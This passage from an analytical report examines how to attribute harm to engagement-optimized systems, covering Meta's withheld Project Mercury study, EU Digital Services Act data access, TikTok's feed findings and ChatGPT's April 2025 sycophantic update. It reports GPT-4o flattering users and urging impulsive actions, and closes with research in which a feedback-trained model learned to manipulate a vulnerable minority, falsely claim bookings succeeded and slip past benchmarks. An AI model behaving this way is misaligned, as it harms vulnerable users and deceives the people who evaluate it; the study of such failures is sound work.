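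The document most relevant to causation came out in a separate group of federal cases. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a filing by US school districts that described Project Mercury, a study Meta began in 2020 with the survey company Nielsen. The researchers had people stop using Facebook, and according to the filing, those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared staying silent to the conduct of tobacco companies.

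Meta said it had stopped the work because the method was flawed. A spokesman argued that people who believed Facebook was bad for them had felt better when they quit, which revealed little about Facebook's actual effect. Staff had made a similar point internally, saying that negative media coverage had influenced the participants.

People in deactivation studies know whether they have left Facebook, so researchers can't give them the equivalent of a placebo, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do. This is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that expectations produced the whole result. The same problem applies to the published deactivation experiment from the 2020 election, which found an effect on mood in the same direction, but only a small one on average.

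Even if Project Mercury's result is correct, it describes the effect of the whole product, not of its ranking alone. The filing is also one side's selection from the company's records, much as the Facebook Papers were Frances Haugen's. Discovery can expose only studies that a company has run, including unpublished ones, so it can't provide a trial of the ranking objective if the company never ran one.

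### Settlements

The states' case against Meta was potentially much larger than K.G.M.'s and covered more than the design of feeds. In *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2026), a federal court considered claims that Meta had deceived the public and broken a children's online privacy law. The judge found factual disputes about whether that law applied to Meta, and complained that neither side had identified the actual statements behind the deception claims.

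Meta settled with the states in August 2026 for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. The size of the settlement is a poor measure of harm. In a hypothetical case, a company that was 90% sure of winning at trial would still face an expected loss of $17.1 billion if losing meant paying $171 billion. Meta's payment may also reflect legal costs, bad publicity and the claims about deception and privacy, and nobody can tell from the total how much of it concerned engagement ranking.

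The second Los Angeles trial also ended in settlements. Kuhl's early July rulings on punitive damages, executives' testimony and expert evidence had largely set the trial's framework, according to the Daily Journal's *LA Judge narrows evidence disputes before 2nd social media trial* (2026). Kuhl uses these early trials as test cases for about 2,000 similar lawsuits. A second verdict would have shown whether another jury blamed the same features for harm to a different young person. The settlements gave the plaintiffs a guaranteed outcome but no finding on what had harmed them.

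The states' settlement includes two terms that could produce better evidence in future, one of which is an independent auditor. If the auditor only checks whether Meta keeps its promises, the audits will reveal little about what causes harm. With access to Meta's randomized tests of different ranking weights, the auditor could directly compare how those weights affect young users.

The other term gives users the option of a feed that isn't personalized. Comparing teenagers who choose it with those who don't would be misleading, because the two groups probably differ in other ways, just as the people who chose X's chronological feed differed from other users. Meta could avoid this problem by offering the option prominently to a random half of users and comparing the two halves. But this would test the effect of personalization and might not test the effect of optimizing for engagement, since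 a feed can show everyone the same posts and still rank them by how many clicks they attract.

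## Access to platform data, from voluntary programmes to European law

Discovery provides access to a company's files only if a lawsuit survives long enough. Researchers without a lawsuit or a leak have mostly depended on data that platforms chose to share, and the terms of sharing determined what they could study. European law now gives researchers a right to request internal data from the largest platforms, but regulators had not approved any of these requests by mid-September 2026.

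### What companies shared voluntarily

In 2018 Facebook promised academics a large dataset through Social Science One. The public had recently learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, held data an academic had collected on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook said that protecting privacy slowed the release, and the main dataset arrived in 2020. It covered web links shared on Facebook and included the number of users in different groups who had seen or clicked each one. Facebook added random noise to these counts so that nobody could identify an individual.

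In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the dataset omitted about half of its US users, those who had not interacted with political pages enough for Facebook to estimate their political leanings. Facebook blamed a technical error. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the dataset's numbers did not match a report the company had published on its most-viewed content.

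An omission like this can badly distort results. Suppose 20 of 50 politically active users saw a false story, but only 5 of 50 inactive users did. The true share is 25%, but researchers whose dataset left out the inactive users would calculate 40%. Nobody could have found the error from the dataset alone.

New York University's Ad Observatory did not rely on Facebook's own figures. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw and Facebook's explanations for showing them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. The researchers said the people who had not consented were advertisers,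 whose ads were already public. The privacy objection was much weaker for a tool built to collect ads than for extensions that copy a whole feed, which can pick up posts by a volunteer's friends.

Twitter used to let academics download up to 10 million tweets a month for free through its API, which outside software uses to request data. It ended free access in 2023. Elon Musk said scammers and manipulators were using the free API to run bots. Charging may well deter some of them, but large-scale access reportedly started at $42,000 a month, more than most research groups could pay.

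The following year Meta closed CrowdTangle, which tracked public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists had used it to show that right-wing pages often dominated the most popular links on Facebook. Meta objected, fairly, that CrowdTangle counted reactions and comments rather than views. A post with 10,000 reactions and 100,000 viewers would outrank one with 5,000 reactions and a million viewers.

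Meta said the replacement, the Meta Content Library, would give a fuller picture and help it meet new legal requirements. The library includes view counts, but researchers must apply for access through the University of Michigan and do much of their analysis in a controlled environment. Most commercial newsrooms lost access.

These tools were best suited to studying what people posted and how others reacted. They could not show what a person's feed would have contained under a different ranking, and none included the ranking weights. In the 2020 election trials, Meta let academics assign people to different feeds but limited which changes they could test.

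Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, points out that demand for independent evidence has grown as access to data has shrunk. Governments are now imposing safety measures on platforms, and someone has to check whether they work. Boutopoulou led the research for a British taskforce, which concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to data access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

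### What Article 40 offers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide access to their data. Slides from an EU DisinfoLab webinar (2025) describe the three kinds of access in Article 40. Regulators can demand the data they need to check whether a company is complying. Academics and civil society groups can get publicly accessible data, and "vetted researchers" can also request data that isn't public.

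Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. The law covers access through tools such as APIs and also protects qualifying researchers who scrape public data, or collect it automatically.

The weakness of this route is that the platform first decides who qualifies. According to *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, the law gives national regulators no explicit role in these requests. ANCOM can only collect evidence of a suspected violation and ask the European Commission to assess it.

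The vetted route reaches further into the company. Its detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which came into force on 29 October 2025. An application goes through these steps:

1. **Application.** A lead researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. Everyone on the team must belong to a research organisation, declare independence from relevant commercial interests and promise to publish the results free of charge. The application describes the data, explains why the project needs it and sets out how the team will protect it.
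2. **Vetting.** The regulator in the platform's country, called the Digital Services Coordinator of establishment, has 80 working days to decide. It can take longer if it gives reasons, and it can consult independent experts.
3. **Formal request.** If the application succeeds, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request". This sets the dates of access and how it will work. For very sensitive data, researchers may have to work inside a secure environment and take nothing out.
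4. **Objection.** The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds: it doesn't have the data, or handing it over would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
5. **Mediation.** A platform that disagrees with the decision can ask for mediation within five working days, at its own expense. The coordinator can decline. If the two sides fail to agree, the coordinator's decision stands, though either can still go to court.

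Mediation can take up to 20 working days to start and 40 to finish. In total, a disputed application could take nearly eight months, even without an extension or court case. This is slow for research on an election, but probably acceptable for a study of long-term harm.

The European Commission says that commercial considerations should lead to stricter conditions on researchers' access to data rather than automatic refusal. Platforms must also supply the codebooks and records of changes that researchers need to understand the data. Without such records, a researcher could easily mistake a change in how the company counts views for a change in what people saw.

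### The first year

An application filed on the first day should have received an answer by about the end of February 2026. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that in May the Commission and national coordinators were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests. In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that coordinators had not yet approved any applications for non-public data, according to Bruns's summary of her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

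Weller described coordinators going through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most of the large platforms because they have their EU headquarters in Ireland. A team that wants to compare platforms needs a separate application for each one. No study of non-public data had yet come out of this route, although some delay is normal in a new system and careful vetting is reasonable when researchers ask for individuals' viewing histories.

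Researchers also have to describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold, but these need not be complete, and Weller called them highly superficial so far. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) notes that neither the DSA nor the detailed rules define "data". Platforms tend to read the word narrowly, as ready-made, anonymized statistics. This would exclude much of what a causal study needs, such as a record of which posts a particular person saw and in what order.

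Platforms raised the privacy argument again during the drafting, objecting that their data was too sensitive to trust researchers with. Weller pointed out that they regularly sell such data. This makes a blanket objection hard to accept, though it doesn't show that every kind of data is safe to share.

The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. One of the three violations was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that banned eligible researchers from scraping. The Commission has since approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

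In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data too burdensome for researchers to obtain, often leaving them with partial or unreliable data. TikTok replied that the demand for easier access conflicted with EU privacy law. The Commission closed another part of its case against Meta in November 2026, when it accepted the company's commitments on reporting illegal posts and appealing against moderation decisions. Its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, doesn't mention any commitment on researcher access.

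### The Commission's cases on addictive design

The Commission can demand internal documents itself rather than wait for researchers. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the DSA. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's argument that features such as infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

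Like the Los Angeles verdict, these cases combined several features, but a third preliminary finding, in November 2026, focused on TikTok's recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed responds to interest in a subject by showing more of it, which can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called the finding EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

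Investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so the case concerns repetition rather than a failure to remove banned material. They also concluded that TikTok's safeguards didn't work. For example, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

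One official told reporters that the investigators had enough information without the exact algorithm. This is probably right for their purposes. The DSA requires large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission says TikTok had identified some of these risks itself but failed to analyse them properly or guard against them. The Commission can win that argument without proving that the engagement objective made anyone ill.

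Attributing harm to the objective would take more evidence, because a feed built on declared interests could also show a teenager hundreds of dieting videos if the teenager had asked for them. The Commission still wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. When Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed from Twitter users' ratings, it was less angry but more one-sided. The remedy may help, but the Commission has not published a comparison of the two objectives on TikTok. It is also keeping its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

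TikTok may already hold some of the missing evidence. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, of the case of Chase Nasca, who took his own life at 16 in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One death can't show what those changes would have done, but if TikTok assigned the group at random, its records could show how much the changes reduced exposure across millions of people, and perhaps whether they affected wellbeing.

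### Which data could show that the objective is to blame?

The value of legal access depends on which kinds of data researchers can get.

| Data | What it can show | Access under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts and reactions | What people post and what draws a response | Public-data route |
| Individual exposure logs | What each person's feed contained | Vetted route; the rules give this as an example |
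| Results of randomized tests | What changed when the company altered the ranking | Vetted route; the rules give A/B tests (randomized comparisons of two versions) as an example |
| Ranking weights | Which predicted actions the system rewards | The rules don't name weights, but their list of examples is open-ended |

Public posts can show that politicians have become more hostile, but not whether the ranking encouraged it. Exposure logs show whether hostile posts reached people, but they mix the effects of ranking with those of whom people follow. To separate the two, a researcher would also need to know which other posts the system could have shown. The European Commission's examples include data on recommendations and on how platforms personalize them, which might cover those other posts.

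As the example of Posts A and B showed, researchers can't separate the weights from the predictions even with a full exposure log. If they had both the weights and the predictions, they could calculate how the order would change if comments counted for less. They would still need a randomized test to measure how users and creators would respond.

Regulators can get the weights more easily than researchers can. Article 40 lets them require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender. A vetted researcher could also ask for the weights, but the platform would almost certainly call them a trade secret. Under the detailed rules, the coordinator could then restrict access to a secure environment. No approved request has yet tested this arrangement.

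The results of company tests would be the most valuable records, because they could include trials of different weights. If they resemble the leaked Facebook tests, though, they will contain little about users' beliefs. Researchers could try to link test records to surveys of the same people, but a secure environment that protects users' identities would make this difficult.

### Can the law order a new experiment?

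Article 40 probably can't force a platform to run a trial comparing engagement weights with another objective. It gives researchers access to data, and the European Commission accepts that a platform may be justified in objecting to a request for data that don't exist. A company that has never run such a trial can truthfully say it has no results, and it may be less willing to run one if outsiders could later ask for the results.

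The Commission might get more direct evidence through its enforcement cases. The DSA lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the ways to reduce risk. If the Commission confirms its findings against TikTok, it could press the company to introduce the adapted recommender system to a random half of users first and measure the difference. This would test the objective directly on a real platform, but the Commission has not announced any such plan.

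A proposed law could also give researchers a useful comparison. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired part of the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform might try to comply by giving a small weight to an occasional survey. But if platforms changed their recommendations substantially, researchers could compare users just below the age limit with those just above it, who would be similar in most other ways. They would need exposure logs and would have to rule out the effects of any other protections that end at the same age.

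The access rules now extend beyond feeds. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Bruns notes that the DSA has no category for large AI services, and that ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web. Researchers will therefore be able to apply for OpenAI's internal data, but it is unclear whether a request could cover how OpenAI trains the assistant or only how the assistant searches.

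## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025, and which audit methods carry over

OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered users. Users could see the flattery, but only OpenAI could examine the training that caused it. The episode is a good test of whether audit methods developed for recommender feeds would also work on assistants.

### The update and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that ChatGPT called people geniuses and told one user, who had jokingly proposed a soggy cereal cafe, that the plan had potential. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025)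 says the model uncritically praised almost any idea, including harmful ones.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. To reduce the flattery quickly, late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users had it back by Tuesday and paying users were due to follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

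### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals it uses in training, but did not say what had changed.

The second explanation, on 2 May, was much more specific. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text, then trains it on examples of ideal answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals and their weights shape how the model behaves, much as the weights on likes and comments shape a feed.

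The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A simplified version of the reward shows how this could happen:

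reward = primary score + w × approval score

Suppose the user asks about the soggy cereal cafe. An honest answer has a primary score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. With no weight on approval, training favours the honest answer. Once the approval weight w rises above 0.5, training favours the flattering one, even though the honest answer still has the higher primary score.

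OpenAI considered other possible causes besides the ratings. The update also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. In its early assessment, the company said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

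If the changes did combine, the flattery may have no single cause. In the example, suppose approval has a weight of 0.3 and another change adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's total. With only the approval signal, the honest answer wins by 0.95 to 0.87. With only the other change, it wins by 0.8 to 0.7. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.97 to 0.95. Removing either change would have prevented the problem, so someone could truthfully call either one the cause.

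The two posts also leave some doubt about what was new. The first presents thumbs ratings as a regular part of training, while the second describes an additional signal. In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's second post, the software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the company had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used them differently in the past. Neither post gives the new signal's weight or any measurement of how much more often the model flattered people.

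### Which tests looked good

OpenAI's standard evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good. Its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version, also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to launch.

The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people like flattery, training on their ratings can produce a flattering model, and that model will also do well in these tests. Facebook's ranking team would have had a similar problem if it had judged a new weight on comments by counting comments.

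OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel before the release to discuss the new version's sycophancy. The accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI doesn't count a Slack discussion as part of its formal testing.

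### What outsiders could establish

Users could show what ChatGPT wrote, when its behaviour changed and when it changed back. They could also detect one of OpenAI's fixes, since Willison had written about the system prompt change before the company's second post. But none of this showed why the model had become more sycophantic, and the thumbs signal was one of several possible causes.

| Possible cause | How it could lead to flattery | Who could test it |
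|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Its instructions might encourage warmth or agreement | Outsiders, if they can run the same model without those instructions |
| Memory | Details from past chats let the model tailor its praise | Outsiders, by comparing accounts with and without a history |
| Paid raters | People hired to score answers may prefer agreement | The developer, by retraining with different ratings |
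| Pretraining data | The model may learn flattery from the text it first trains on | The developer, by testing the model before and after later training |
| Thumbs ratings | Users may reward answers that please them | The developer, by retraining without the ratings |

The sudden change in behaviour helps narrow the list of possible causes. Anything that stayed the same between March and April can't explain why sycophancy rose on 25 April, although it could explain why the model was already sycophantic. The original pretraining data and the paid raters' general preferences are therefore less likely explanations for the rise, but new data or ratings added with the update could still explain it.

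OpenAI's prompt change is weak evidence too. Adding an instruction not to flatter people helped, but that doesn't show the old prompt was at fault, because such an instruction can also hide a tendency that training produced.

OpenAI's admission is still some evidence of the cause, because the company was reporting its own mistake and had access to the training records. But it called its conclusions an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so its explanation is an informed judgement rather than the result of a published experiment.

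### Choosing the version that people came back to

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and reported that engineers had narrowed many candidate versions of the April update down to the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team objected that HH was too eager to continue conversations and praise people, but OpenAI released it anyway.

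This adds a second way users' approval could have shaped the model. Suppose OpenAI had trained ten versions without thumbs ratings, and they differed in warmth only by chance. If flattery brings people back, choosing the version with the highest return rate would still tend to favor a flattering one. An investigator who looked only at the reward signals would miss this, just as someone who read only Facebook's weights would miss the tests managers used to choose them.

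Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded after the rollback that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This matches the company's public account, but it probably comes from the same internal investigation and so isn't independent confirmation.

The investigation also revealed a problem with the version OpenAI restored, a March update called GG. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. If OpenAI first added the thumbs signal in April, something else must have caused GG's sycophancy. Anyone who measured the April update against GG would have found only the additional flattery, because GG was already sycophantic.

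OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman said the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows ChatGPT is useful. But as with children's return visits to Instagram, the return rate alone can't show whether people benefit. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the newer and less validating default model, GPT-5, wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. This is good evidence of commercial pressure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained any particular model to maximize return visits.

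### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that the company published a post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve. OpenAI also acknowledged that its protections could degrade in long conversations.

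A suit filed that November alleges that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, a much larger change than the April update (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). OpenAI had introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and modified it several times before April 2025. In Raine's case, the conversations about suicide began in March 2025, so the April update can't have started them. OpenAI's explanation of that update is therefore of limited use to families whose relatives used other versions, but it does show that the company thought user ratings could make a model more agreeable.

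Eight US states sued OpenAI in separate courts on 14 October 2026. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Arizona alleges the company designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged use, including by children.

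Inferring the company's intention from the model's behaviour is the weakest part of this argument. A model that OpenAI never trained for engagement could still flatter people because of its pretraining data or paid raters. The states may not need this inference to win, since a company can mislead customers about safety whatever its training objective was. As in the New Mexico case against Meta, a verdict on those grounds would provide little evidence of what caused the behaviour.

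OpenAI replied that it has built protections for younger users and gives break reminders during long sessions. It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average can't show whether a small number of vulnerable people are being harmed, which is the states' concern. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure isn't a count of people harmed by ChatGPT, because some would have had these symptoms anyway. To estimate the harm, critics would need to know how common the symptoms are among similar people who don't use it.

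Lawsuits over violence raise the same legal question as the Buffalo shooting case. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT had encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the court accepts that argument, it would not have to decide whether the chatbot influenced him. OpenAI has failed to halt another suit, over a murder-suicide in which ChatGPT allegedly validated a man's belief that his mother was spying on him (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

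In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 13 of the private suits together, partly so that they could share discovery, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August another judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lawyers to lead the families' side. Lawyers who filed four more suits in October expect them to join the group, and the families' cases were still pending in San Francisco at the start of December.

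These families have chat histories that record every message, a kind of evidence that people suing over feeds usually lack. The Buffalo families, for example, could not show exactly what the gunman had seen on each platform. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes a father in Lebanon who found that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son's sessions with ChatGPT before the boy's death. A transcript can show what someone read and when, but not why the model wrote it or whether the person would otherwise have lived. Discovery could help explain why the model wrote it, since OpenAI should have records of its reward signals and A/B tests.

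### Which feed audits still work

A feed ranks existing posts, while an assistant writes new text in response to each message. Some audit methods need only small changes to work on assistants, but others require a list of posts to reorder.

| Method used on feeds | Closest equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|
| Sock-puppet audit | Scripted conversations |
| Data donation | Donated chats |
| Counterfactual bot | Replaying a real conversation with another model |
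| Chronological baseline | No clear equivalent |
| Re-ranking in the browser | None |
| Company trial | A/B test of two model versions |

Scripted conversations are in some ways better than sock puppets. A researcher can ask the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached, and check whether the answer moves towards that opinion. Repeating each version many times averages out random variation between answers. Haroon and colleagues had to give each of their YouTube puppets a history of 100 videos before testing, while an assistant will respond to one sentence about the user.

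Short scripts can miss problems that develop over hours. Nina Vasan directs a Stanford lab that helped test GPT-5 in October 2025. She found it better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental-health problems but unable to detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. Researchers could write longer scripts, but each prepared message would have to make sense whatever the assistant had just written. They could instead have a language model play the user, but they would then have to show that it behaves like a real person.

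Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. A team that started writing scripts when the complaints appeared would have been too late to compare the versions. It would have needed to be running a fixed set of conversations every day before the update.

Donated chats show how people use an assistant, including in long and personal conversations that researchers might not think to script. They include both sides of the exchange, so researchers can check whether the assistant praised a plan before or after the user became attached to it. But people who donate chats may differ from those who don't, and the most troubled users may be the least willing or able to share theirs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with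 ChatGPT, but a collection of cases like this can't show how often such conversations happen.

A donated chat also doesn't show what a different assistant would have written. Researchers could replay the user's messages to another model, much as counterfactual bots copied real viewers' histories on YouTube, but the comparison is fair only for the next reply. If the original assistant told someone to quit their job and the other model advised against it, the user's next message, thanking the assistant for its support, would no longer make sense.

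### Flattering compared with what?

A newest-first list is an imperfect but simple baseline for a feed. An assistant has no obvious equivalent. A model trained only to predict text is a poor substitute because it may not behave like an assistant at all. Another company's assistant differs in data, training and instructions as well as in any use of approval ratings. An earlier version of the same assistant may be the best choice, but it may already be sycophantic, as GG showed.

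The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose a new version praises bad business plans 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the previous version and 20% for a rival. The new version praises bad plans 1.5 times as often as its predecessor and three times as often as its rival. The first comparison measures the effect of one update, and the second includes everything that differs between the two companies, so neither isolates the effect of training the model on user approval.

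Factual questions avoid part of this difficulty because researchers can compare the answers with the truth. If a user insists on a wrong date and the assistant agrees, the assistant is wrong regardless of how other assistants respond. Researchers have no such standard for how warmly an assistant should respond to someone's poem or divorce, and the lawsuits mostly allege harm from personal conversations.

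### Why nobody can re-rank an assistant

Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X, then surveyed the users. ChatGPT gives only one answer, so there is nothing to reorder, but an extension could have a second model rewrite the answer with less flattery, and researchers could then survey the users. This would test whether flattery affects people, but not whether training on approval caused the flattery.

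Developers face a related difficulty because an assistant's reward signals act during training, whereas a ranking formula is part of the running system. When Facebook set the weight of angry reactions to zero, the change took effect as soon as the software used the new weight. By the time someone sends an assistant a message, the reward signals have already shaped the model's billions of internal numbers, so OpenAI couldn't simply set the thumbs signal to zero that weekend. It had to put back an older model, which also undid the changes to memory and data. The rollback was a clean test of the whole update, but it could not separate the effects of the individual changes. Interpretability researchers try to trace sycophancy to particular patterns inside a model, though finding the pattern would not by itself show which training signal produced it.

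Developers' A/B tests have the same limit when the two versions differ in several ways. Some collaborations give outsiders a closer look. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration* concludes that both the model's behaviour and the user's could influence outcomes. The researchers studied how people use ChatGPT and how it affects them, not which reward signals made it behave as it did.

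### Training a model on approval

Several companies publish language models that anyone can download and train further, so an outside researcher can add an approval signal to a model's training and observe how its behavior changes. Outsiders can't run this kind of experiment on feeds. Nobody outside Meta, for example, can build a working copy of Facebook, with its users and posts, and change what it maximizes.

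Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this a few months before OpenAI's update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated three steps:

1. The model holds conversations with simulated users, played by other language models.
2. The simulated users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
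3. Training makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the new version goes back to the first step.

The experiment used about 128,000 starting points across four kinds of conversation, in which simulated users wanted support for harmful habits, asked for advice about a risky choice, talked about politics or tried to book a ticket. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The model encouraged drug use and theft when users wanted it to, and agreed with their political views, however extreme. In the booking conversations, where the software always failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

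These results came from tests in which every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. In a more realistic version of the therapy-style conversations, only 2% did. The model learned to recognize those users from details about their character and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could still identify the 2% when the researchers didn't directly state that these users were gullible.

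This comparison is the most informative part of the experiment for attribution because the same model, after the same training, treated two groups differently depending on what each group had rewarded. That makes it hard to blame the pretraining data or further training in general. It also gives some reason to examine the ratings closely, since a developer could see good results for almost everyone while the model learned to exploit a few people.

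Standard tests largely failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two published benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. When every user rewarded bad behaviour, training often had no effect on the scores, and when only 2% did, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up as much as 75% of the total.

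Scripted audits would have similar trouble finding a small group. Morosini and colleagues used 14 personas to test X's feed. If 2% of an assistant's users were vulnerable, a random sample of 14 users would have about a 75% chance of including none of them. If the vulnerable share were 0.07%, the share of ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, even a random sample of 1,000 would miss the group about half the time. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing vulnerable personas, but they first have to guess which details the model responds to.

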